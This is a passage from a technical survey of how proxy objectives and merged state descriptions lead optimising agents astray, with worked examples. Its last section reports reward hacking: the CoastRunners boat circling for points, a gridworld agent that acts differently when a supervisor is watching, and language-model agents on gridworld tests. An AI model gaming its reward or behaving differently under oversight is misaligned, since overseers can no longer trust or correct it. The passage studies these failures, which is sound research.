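Compactness leads to harm because, among the states within budget that have at least the chosen utility, one must have the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower the omitted feature and spend what it saves on a mentioned one. If the lower bound allows this, the new state has a higher proxy score than any state with at least the chosen utility, so the system ends up with less than that utility. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would be −5.68. Lowering the bound further would reduce true utility without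 limit, while happiness would never exceed 4.32.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of these four features cannot exceed 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature equals 5. Optimising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement leads to 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a true utility of 14.1. If the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where true utility is 18, optimising this proxy lowers true utility.

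The paper says that this example meets the conditions of the second theorem, but it does not. The theorem requires a cost that rises with every feature, and squaring makes −3 units of diversity cost as much as 3 units. The system therefore stops at zero diversity however low the bound is, which limits the harm.

One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it is too weak to explain actual harm, because the theorem applies only when a lower bound is low enough. Neth's example satisfies compactness, but a system that starts at (2, 2) still makes things better because beauty cannot fall below 0.

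The other objection is that compactness is too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound satisfies it. If utility can never fall below some level, every state within budget has at least that much utility, and those states extend downward without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states in the same order, and the proxy still takes the system from (3, 3) to a worse state, but compactness no longer holds. The example does not refute the theorem, which concerns unlimited losses, but it shows that compactness cannot be the general explanation of why proxies fail, since limited losses matter too.

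### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so it cannot lead to a best state. Neth's example satisfies the condition because beauty is 3.32 in the best state, which is above its lower bound.

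Compactness does not guarantee Minimal Balance. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, so that x uses much more of the budget than before. Compactness holds, but the best feasible state has x = 0, and maximising the proxy selects that state.

Minimal Balance implies only that the system misses the best state, but the system might still improve on its starting state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, because no feasible state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where true utility is only 4.

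These conditions also assume less about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better or worse than the starting state.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there is often a reason for the way things are. But the condition assumes most of what it is meant to explain. The first theorem shows that every unmentioned feature falls to its bound, and Actual Balance adds that such states are worse than the starting state. Whether a proxy does harm therefore depends on whether the condition holds in that case. To check this, a designer must know about the omitted feature and how bad things would be without it.

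The example suggests that care matters most where things are already going well, because a proxy is more likely to do harm there, other things equal. The state (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units in the budget, which leaves so much room for improvement that even a crude proxy helps. The state (3, 3) uses 16 and is already close to the best.

### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of the damage. Let s₀ be the starting state, s* the state that maximizes the proxy, and u the true utility. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the result with the best feasible state, and *actual proxy loss* compares it with the start:

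$$\ell_1=\max_s u(s)-u(s^*)\qquad\qquad \ell_2=u(s_0)-u(s^*)$$

In the example, ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, wherever the system starts. Actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). If working out the true utility and maximizing it would reduce utility by less than 2.40, doing so is better than using the proxy. If it would reduce utility by more than that and the system starts at (2, 2), using the proxy is still better than doing nothing. These measures need a utility scale on which differences have meaning, so they assume more than the two balance conditions do.

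Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. Theoretical work often compares a system with the best possible one, which does not separate harmful systems from useful ones that could have been better. Marklund et al. instead compare a system with a *baseline*, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed it. The baseline includes the changes people would make anyway, whereas Neth compares against a fixed starting state.

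A system can fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a sequence of random states. The further a system falls from the baseline toward that value, the more catastrophic it is.

### Broad and narrow utilities

Neth concludes that anyone applying decision theory faces a dilemma. A *broad* utility function depends on many features and might capture what people value, but it is usually too complicated to write down. A *narrow* one depends on only a few features, such as money, and is simple enough to use, but maximizing it eventually does harm if Actual Balance holds. Neth expects the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, because training involves a lot of optimization and one system may operate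 across the whole world.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second is 1 divided by the average probability with which a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome. The second factor matters because a designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify safe ones among many possibilities.

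For example, suppose the safety threshold is a reward of 0.5 and the reward from pursuing an unrelated goal is taken to be 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a probability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

This calculation assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version of the result divides outcomes into cells and assumes that all outcomes in a cell have the same value, which is the ideal case for a coarse objective. The probability of reaching a *cell* then replaces the probability of reaching a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a cell is so varied that the system can almost always reach some part of it, the second factor falls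 to about 1, and the minimum falls to 2.3 bits. The size of the minimum therefore depends heavily on whether large groups of outcomes are equally good. The group "delivered intact" is smaller than it looks, because it would have to exclude deliveries that caused any other kind of damage.

### Obeying the axioms, changing the proxy and stopping early

One response to the dilemma is that nobody needs to write down a utility function, because any agent that obeys axioms such as Savage's acts as if it had one. Neth replies that the axioms allow almost any utility function. A system that cares only about x satisfies them, and so could a system that kills everyone. Also requiring the system to learn human preferences would not avoid the difficulty, because learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function.

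Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the state changes. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility gained by allocating a little more of the budget to it. In Neth's example, the state (2, 4) uses the whole budget, and a small amount of budget at that state adds four times as much happiness as beauty. Maximizing happiness therefore raises true utility at first, from 6 to 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32). Beyond that point, beauty has the higher sensitivity, so the designer should stop the system or change the proxy.

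Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy based on the most sensitive features improves true utility near the current state, provided the system sacrifices unmentioned features only to increase mentioned ones. Otherwise, the system might give up a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. They prove a stronger result for a system that leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged. If the designer keeps updating the proxy to consist of the most and least sensitive features, the system eventually reaches the best feasible state.

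Neth objects that these methods require the designer to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they cannot do that. The stronger result also assumes compactness and requires the system to keep some features constant, even though nobody may be able to measure them. These are serious problems, but the first result requires less than Neth's objection suggests. With a single-feature proxy, the designer needs to know only which feature currently has the highest sensitivity. A department might know that it needs better papers more than additional ones, even if it cannot measure quality precisely.

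Neth's preferred strategy requires even less information. The designer uses the best available proxy, stops when true utility starts to fall, and tries to find a better proxy. Suppose the system starts at (2, 2) and first spends the unused budget on happiness. True utility rises to 6 at (4, 2) and falls only when the system starts reducing beauty. Stopping there is much better than continuing until true utility falls to 4.25. But a system that starts at (3, 3) could reduce beauty from the first step, in which case stopping can only limit the loss.

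The designer also has to notice the decline. Neth notes that the effects may be delayed and that other causes, such as a natural disaster, may lower true utility at the same time. The system must also allow people to switch it off. Neth still thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help even when the proxy contains very little information. If some policies that look equally good beforehand are actually better than others, then optimizing some proxy to some degree improves on the starting level. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that degree.

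### Hackable rewards

In reinforcement learning, *reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines two reward functions as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward.

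Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms has a higher proxy score than another set but a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

Giving every room the same reward can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, that reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

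These results depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that omits the kitchen ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen for certain, although their true values are 0.5 and 1, respectively.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, a proxy that is not constant on the set is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so unless the two rewards agree on the whole ranking, some small change in those frequencies raises one value and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, because that set includes small variations too.

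A finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward if the policies' frequencies do not all lie on a single line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. With two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable. The same paper shows that errors in a system's model of its environment can reverse rankings in a similar way, and that restricting the system to a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative model.

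Hackability is a much weaker warning than Actual Balance. Neth's proxy ranks (4.25, 0) above (3, 3), so it misranks some states wherever the system starts, yet maximizing it still improves on (2, 2). Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward even if the system is unlikely to find them. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

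### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to Neth's actual proxy loss. The definition starts with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that policy produces. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and does not count every imperfect result as hacking.

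In one example, a designer wants to shorten journey times and uses average speed as a proxy. In ordinary traffic, journey times fall as average speed rises. But self-driving cars can raise the average by blocking a ramp onto the highway, which keeps traffic on the highway moving while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

Neth's model offers one explanation of why such correlations disappear. Happiness and beauty can rise together while much of the budget is unused, but once the system has spent it all, more of one means less of the other.

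Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement that a new policy makes:

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The true and proxy gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r, and χ² measures how far the new policy's frequencies of states and actions differ from the base policy's. For example, if r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower limit on the true gain is −0.25, so the new policy might do worse than the base policy.

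This suggests training a system to maximize the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of about −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while training with the penalty raised it to −1,150. That last figure is for the best penalty strength tried, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble identifying. The formula gives a recommended strength, but it depends on r, which the designer would have to estimate.

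*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against all the proxies that correlate strongly enough with the true reward, so that its performance depends less on any one of them. Both methods use the base policy to determine which situations are normal. The lower limit does not apply to a policy that enters situations the base policy never produces, because a correlation measured in ordinary traffic does not show what happens in them.

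## Reward functions defined over merged states

A reward that leaves out a feature merges the states that differ only in that feature. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *state abstraction*. They have studied it mainly as a way to speed up learning, but their results also show when merging states leads a system to the wrong actions. The conditions for merging states without causing wrong actions are stricter than for a single decision, because an action affects later states as well as the current reward.

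### Building a smaller decision process

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). In one of Abel's examples, an agent must walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Each detailed state specifies the agent's position along and across the hallway. Only the position along the hallway matters, so φ can drop the other coordinate. A hallway 20 cells long and 5 wide then has 20 abstract states instead of 100.

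Planning with the abstract states requires rewards and transition probabilities for them. The usual method gives each detailed state a weight w(s), with the weights inside each abstract state adding up to 1, and takes averages. For an abstract state x and an action a,

$$R_\phi(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}w(s)\,R(s,a)\qquad\qquad T_\phi(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}w(s)\sum_{s'\in x'}T(s'\mid s,a)$$

The delivery robot's "delivered" cell combines intact and broken parcels. The correct weights are 0.6 for intact parcels and 0.4 for broken ones on the fast route, but 0.98 and 0.02 on the slow route, so no single set of weights is correct for both routes.

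### Coarse rewards and coarse observations

Merging states can limit what an agent sees, what its reward depends on, or both. An agent that sees only merged states has to act the same way in all the detailed states it cannot tell apart. If only the reward is defined over merged states, the agent can still act differently in detailed states that were merged.

Suppose half of a robot's parcels hold glass and half hold books. Taking the stairs delivers any parcel intact but takes two moves. Using a chute takes one move, but glass arrives broken and books get stuck and never arrive. The reward is 10 for any delivery, and each extra move multiplies it by 0.9. The true value of a broken delivery is −20.

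| Robot | Glass | Books | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the parcels apart | Stairs | Stairs | 9 | 9 |
| Can tell them apart | Chute | Stairs | 9.5 | −5.5 |

A robot that cannot tell the parcels apart avoids the chute, because half its deliveries would fail. A better sensor raises its reward but also causes a great deal of harm. With the correct reward, the extra information could not make a robot that plans well do worse on average, because the robot could always ignore it.

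Designers sometimes keep a reward coarse to make it easier to read. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) restricts some rewards to an abstracted set of features for this reason, but also asks for *invariance*, meaning that the best policies under the new reward are still best under the original. The reward of 10 for any delivery lacks this property once the robot can recognise glass.

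If the merged states have equal rewards, the coarse reward is the true reward, and an agent that observes the full state loses no reward by optimizing it. But an agent can still choose very bad actions if it observes only the abstract states.

### Equal rewards, different actions

A robot steps out of a lift with a parcel. The customer's door is to the left on 60% of floors and to the right on the other 40%. If the robot turns the wrong way, it reaches a wall and ends up back at the lift. Reaching the door is worth 10, every extra move multiplies that by 0.9, and standing at the lift is worth 0 on any floor. The robot can instead leave the parcel with the caretaker, which is worth 7.

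Merge the two kinds of floor into one state, "at the lift", with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the merged model, turning left reaches the door with probability 0.6 and otherwise returns the robot to "at the lift", where it has another 0.6 chance. The value V of always turning left therefore satisfies

$$V=0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0.9\times V$$

which gives V = 9.375. That is the best score in the merged model, so the robot always turns left. But on a floor where the door is to the right, turning left fails every time. The plan is really worth 10 on 60% of floors and 0 on the rest, for an average of 6, and the robot would have done better to see the caretaker.

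| Plan | Value in the merged model | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 9.375 | 6 |
| Always turn right | 8.70 | 4 |
| Toss a coin before each turn | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| Leave the parcel with the caretaker | 7 | 7 |

A robot that could see which kind of floor it was on would score 10. One that couldn't see this but remembered its last turn could try left and then right, and would average 9.6. The merged list of states doesn't record the last turn. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) note in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent cannot see the full state, policies based only on its latest observation can be arbitrarily bad.

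### Why the weights depend on the policy

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are correct when the robot first leaves the lift. After a failed left turn, the robot must be on a floor with the door to the right, so the correct weights are 0 and 1, but the merged model still uses 0.6 and 0.4. It evaluates the coin-tossing plan correctly because a random turn fails half the time on either kind of floor, so a failure doesn't make either kind more likely.

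What happens next in the merged process therefore depends on earlier history as well as the current abstract state and action, so the process is no longer Markov. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this is hard to see in the usual construction, because fixed weights make the abstract process Markov by definition. To match the real process, the weights would have to follow the true frequencies of the detailed states, which can change with the policy and from one step to the next. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same problem with two merged states that lead to different places. No single abstract process is faithful to the original, and different weights produce different abstract processes.

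One might try to fix this by taking the weights from the policy itself. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) gives a formula in which d_π(s) is how often policy π visits state s:

$$w_\pi(s)=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'\in\phi(s)}d_\pi(s')}$$

For the robot that always turns left, this method multiplies each visit by 0.9 for every earlier move, as is done for rewards. On floors with the door to the left, the robot leaves the lift on its first move, so these floors contribute 0.6 visits. On the others it never leaves, so they contribute 0.4 × 10 = 4 visits. Dividing by the total of 4.6 gives weights of 0.13 and 0.87, and with these the merged model gives "always left" its correct value of 6.

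These weights are correct only for that policy. Under them, "always right" appears to be worth 9.85, so the robot switches to it, although its true value is 4. Recalculating the weights for the new policy makes "always left" look best again, at 9.93. A robot that kept updating its weights would alternate between plans worth 6 and 4 and never try the caretaker.

Weights matter less for rewards than for transitions. If all the states in a cell have the same reward, any weights give the same average. The paper that presents the formula assumes throughout that rewards are equal within each cell. The lift example satisfies this assumption, so its error comes entirely from the transitions.

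### Which states are safe to merge

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies merges by what the merged states have in common. Abel describes five of these types. Each condition in the table implies the ones below it. The guarantees apply to an agent that plans in the merged model with fixed weights.

| What the merged states share | What planning in the merged model guarantees |
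|---|---|
| The reward for each action, and its probability of leading to each abstract state | The model is exact whatever the weights |
| The value of each action under every policy | Every policy on the abstract list gets its correct value |
| The value of each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | The best policy is still best, and each action gets its correct value |
| The best action and its value | The best policy is still best, but other actions may get the wrong value |
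| The best action only | The list can express the best policy, but planning may not find it |

The two kinds of floor meet none of these conditions. They have the same reward, and the same value to a robot that can tell them apart, but no action is best on both.

Sharing both the best action and its value is enough, because no other action can then have a higher average value across the merged states. Suppose the best action is worth 9 in each state. Every other action is worth at most 9 in each, so its average is at most 9 whatever the weights.

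This argument fails if the values differ. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example in which an agent chooses twice between a "solid" and a "dashed" action. Choosing solid first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, where both actions give 3. Choosing dashed first gives 1 and leads to a poor state, where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. The highest possible total is 3, from choosing solid and then dashed.

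Dashed is a best action in both of the later states, but merging them leads the agent to a worse plan. After the merge, both opening moves lead to the same abstract state, and dashed gives 1 more reward on the way, so the agent learns to choose dashed twice, for a total of 2. The agent could still follow the better plan using the merged states, so Abel lists a loss of zero for this type of merge in a table of what each type can represent. Abel also reports Li, Walsh and Littman's theorem that an agent that plans with such a merged model may choose a policy worse than the best one.

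Most of these conditions are also hard to check in advance. Comparing states by their best actions or optimal values requires knowing those actions or values, and Abel remarks that an agent that has already solved the problem has little use for a simpler version of it.

A different approach allows merged states to have unequal rewards. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, require that the abstract description be enough to predict which detailed state each action leads to and whether the agent can take that action. Each abstract state then records the previous description, the action taken, and the new description. This fixes the probabilities of the detailed states within each abstract state, so the model can average their rewards correctly. The value of any policy over these abstract states equals its average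 value in the detailed process.

For the delivery robot, this means recording the route with each delivery, so that each route's deliveries have a separate average, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

### A learner that never finds the goal

A learner can fail to find the best policy even when that policy can still be expressed over the merged states. Abel proves this with an example of three states in a row. The agent starts in the left-hand state and can move left, move right or stay. Staying in the right-hand state gives a reward of 1 each time, and staying in either of the others gives 0.001. With a discount of 0.95, the best plan is to go right twice and then stay, for a total discounted reward of about 18.

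The abstraction merges the left-hand and middle states, whose action values are similar. Moving right is the best action in both, so the merge costs nothing in principle. The learner is R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every action as highly rewarding until it has tried it a set number of times. Here it tries the actions in a fixed order:

1. It moves left from the left-hand state, hits the end of the row and stays where it is.
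2. It moves right, into the middle state.
3. It stays there and collects 0.001.
4. It moves left, back to where it started, and repeats the cycle.

The learner never reaches the right-hand state because it only ever moves right from the left-hand state. In its records for the merged state, moving right has never led anywhere new, and staying gives the highest reward. It therefore stays forever, collecting a total reward of about 0.02 and making an unlimited number of mistakes.

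A planner that gave the two merged states equal weight would have calculated that moving right reaches the goal half the time, and would have chosen correctly. The learner's own behaviour gave the middle state a weight of zero for that action. The weights depend on the action as well as the state, as Starre and colleagues define them.

Abel ran the experiment for 250 steps, and R-MAX with merged states did not get close to a good policy. In Abel's other tests, results depended heavily on which states were merged. Merges estimated from earlier tasks helped agents learn in a four-room maze whose cells also had an irrelevant colour, but treating each room as a single state "devastated" learning in a larger maze without colours.

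Starre and colleagues identify a general reason why guarantees for learning algorithms fail after states are merged. Most proofs assume that repeated trials of an action in a state are independent. In the lift example the trials are not independent, because after one left turn fails, every later left turn on that floor will fail too. Starre and colleagues replace the assumption with a statistical inequality that allows for dependence, and recover a guarantee for R-MAX when merged states have similar rewards and similar transitions to other abstract states. Abel's chain does not meet this condition, because moving right leads to the goal from the middle state but never from the left-hand one.

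### How much approximate merging can cost

Few states match exactly, so most practical methods merge states that are merely close. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is γ, and merged states differ by at most ε in the value of each action under optimal play. Abel proves that the best policy in the merged model loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy overall. The proof shows that the merged model misjudges each action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). It can overvalue a bad action and undervalue a good one by that much, so one wrong choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Repeating such choices at every step multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

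With a discount of 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.02/0.0001 = 200, twice that total, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005, and at 0.001 it still allows a loss of 20. In the three-state chain, with Abel's tolerance of 0.1, the bound is four times the largest possible total, although the best merged policy loses nothing.

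Abel also bounds the loss when the merged states have similar rewards and transitions. The corrected form of that bound has the same (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so a reward error of 0.01 with perfect transitions again gives 200. (The version that Abel first proved had a cube there and would have given 20,000.) Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sharper bound that treats the two kinds of error separately:

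$$\frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states, and ε_P is the largest difference in their transition probabilities, summed over the abstract states they can lead to. A reward error of 0.01 alone now causes a loss of at most 2 out of 100, but a transition error of 0.01 can still cause a loss of 99.

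The reward term is small because reward errors add up across steps without compounding. An error of at most 0.01 a step changes any policy's total by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. The merged reward may overvalue the policy it recommends by 1 and undervalue the best policy by 1, for a loss of at most 2. This bound does not depend on what the agent can see, so it also holds for an agent that sees everything, provided the coarse reward is within 0.01 of the true one in *every* state. A small average error would not be enough. The robot with the chute had a reward that was exactly right for every delivery by the stairs, but it chose the chute, where the reward was wrong by 30.

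Two recent papers suggest that worst-case losses matter. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent can lose in an episode when it treats each group of merged states as one. It also proves the bound tight up to a constant factor, so in some problems the loss is about that large. *Windowed A-K-MDP* (2026) scores an abstraction by its loss at the worst starting state, because an average can hide a large loss at a rare but critical state. In the lift example, always turning left loses 4 on average, but the loss is 0 on most floors and 10 on the rest.

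In practice, losses can also be much smaller than the bounds. Abel tested approximate merging on a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger. At tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without reducing the policy's value. Beyond that, the value dropped sharply, so a designer who loosened the tolerance gradually would get little warning. Abel's explanation for the drop is that the taxi earns its reward only by completing the trip, so once merging removes a detail that the trip depends on, the taxi earns almost nothing.

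"Close enough" also fails to define a partition. If three states have values of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 and the tolerance is 0.01, the middle one is close enough to both others, but those two are not close enough to each other. Finding the shortest list of merged states that respects the tolerance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is quick on all large problems. Abel instead divides the range of values into buckets and merges two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same bucket. This is quick and has the same bound on the loss, but the list can be up to 2ⁿ times as long as the shortest one, where n is the number of actions (16 times as long with four actions).

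Splitting merged states does not always tighten a bound either. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found planning problems involving chance in which every way of splitting one merged group in two made the bound strictly worse. They had expected splitting to tighten the bound, as it does in problems without chance.

### When coarser information costs nothing

Two papers give exact conditions under which an agent loses nothing by seeing less. Wang (2026), in *Revelation Control*, shows that an agent with coarse information does as well as one with detailed information exactly when the coarse information is always enough to pick a decision that is best given the details. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give a similar condition for an agent that cannot see the full physical state. It loses nothing if one action is best in all the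 states that fit its observations, except for a set of states with total probability zero.

For a choice between two actions, Meng and colleagues also give the exact loss. Let δ be the advantage of one action over the other in the true state, which is negative where the other is better. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(E|\delta|-|E\,\delta|\bigr)$$

where E is an average over the states the agent cannot tell apart. If δ never changes sign, the two terms are equal and the loss is zero. If both signs have positive probability, the loss is positive.

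We can check the formula on the delivery robot that could not identify glass. Two parcels in five hold glass, and for these the slow route is better by 6.8 − (−19) = 25.8. For the rest, the fast route is better by 9.5 − 8 = 1.5. So E|δ| is 0.4 × 25.8 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 11.22, and Eδ is 10.32 − 0.9 = 9.42. Half the difference is 0.9, the same loss per trip as before. Wang's version of the formula is more direct. It takes the smaller of 10.32 and 0.9, because the robot chooses the route with the larger total advantage and loses the advantage of the other.

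If the fast route delivered only 75% of parcels, it would be worth 7.5 for parcels without glass. The slow route would then be better for every parcel, so a glass detector would not improve the robot's choice of route, however much it improved the robot's predictions of breakage.

Choosing the right action can require very little information. Meng and colleagues consider an agent with two possible actions, each of which sends an object to an uncertain point on a plane. The agent wants to minimize the object's expected squared distance from a target. Three numbers are enough to choose correctly for any target. Two are the coordinates of the difference between the actions' average landing points, and the third is the difference between their average squared distances from a fixed origin. The average landing points alone are not enough, because two actions can have the same average landing point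 while one scatters the object more widely.

These conditions describe an agent that makes the best possible use of what it sees. In Abel's chain, moving right is best in both of the merged states, so merging them does not prevent such an agent from acting optimally, but R-MAX still never reaches the goal. Wang adds that a summary can be good enough for the present decision and still omit a distinction that will matter later.

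The conditions also assume that the agent's reward is correct. By Wang's formula, the ability to tell glass from books is worth 0.5 per parcel to the robot with the chute, because its average reward rises from 9 to 9.5. But the true value of its deliveries falls by 14.5.

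## Cases from reinforcement learning and language-model agents

The robot with the chute is a made-up example, but researchers have recorded many real systems that earned a high reward by doing something their designers did not want. In some cases, the objective gave the same value to situations that differed greatly in worth. In others, the objective distinguished the situations adequately but gave them the wrong values, or the system was mistaken about what its action would do. Using more detailed states helps only in the first kind of case, where merging different situations caused the mistake.

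### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

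The score is the same for runs that finish and runs that don't if they hit the same number of targets, and it favoured circling. If the state description separated the two kinds of run, a designer who wants a race would rank finishing above not finishing. But separating them would not have changed the agent's behaviour unless the score also included a large enough bonus for finishing. Suppose humans average 100 points and the agent averages 120. A player who finishes with 100 points would then beat the agent only if the bonus were more than 20. In a longer run the boat would keep scoring by circling, so the bonus would have to be larger.

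DeepMind (2020) gives a different diagnosis. A *shaping reward* rewards an agent for steps toward a goal, which makes the goal easier to learn. It can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*, which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some number assigned to the agent's state, so going round in a circle earns nothing overall. DeepMind treats the points as a shaping reward that failed this condition, although in OpenAI's account the points came with the game and nobody had added a shaping reward. The diagnosis still suggests another repair, which is to reward progress along the course and subtract that reward when the boat turns round. This also needs finer states, since the objective would have to depend on where the boat is.

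### A box that nobody can move back

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments. Each has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. In the side-effects environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. If the agent takes the shorter path, it cannot move the box back afterwards.

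The reward is the same wherever the box ends up, so it favours the shorter path. The performance function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. So if the shorter path leaves the box in a corner, the performance function ranks a harmless detour higher as long as the detour takes fewer than ten extra steps.

Refining the states would fix this case completely, because the performance function is the reward with the box's position added. Leike and colleagues wanted a more general solution, since nobody can list in advance every object a robot might break. They discuss proposals to penalize any large change to the environment, but note that these are probably sensitive to the variables used to measure change. If so, the designer still has to choose a list of states.

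Another of their environments has the opposite fault, because its reward draws a distinction it should ignore. The agent can take a shortcut across a tile, and it loses reward for this only when a supervisor is present. The designers want it to behave the same way in both cases. Merging "supervisor present" with "supervisor absent" would fix the problem, but describing states in more detail would not.

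In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these environments to text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not mention the goal or the rewards. In the box environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 41.18 on the reward and 34.78 on the hidden measure, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 32.32 and 22.82. With the original penalties, which never exceed 10, these gaps mean that the box got stuck in at least 64% of GPT-5-mini's episodes and 95% of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's. These results show how easily the damage happens, but because the models were not told about the rewards, they do not show that the models caused it to earn reward.

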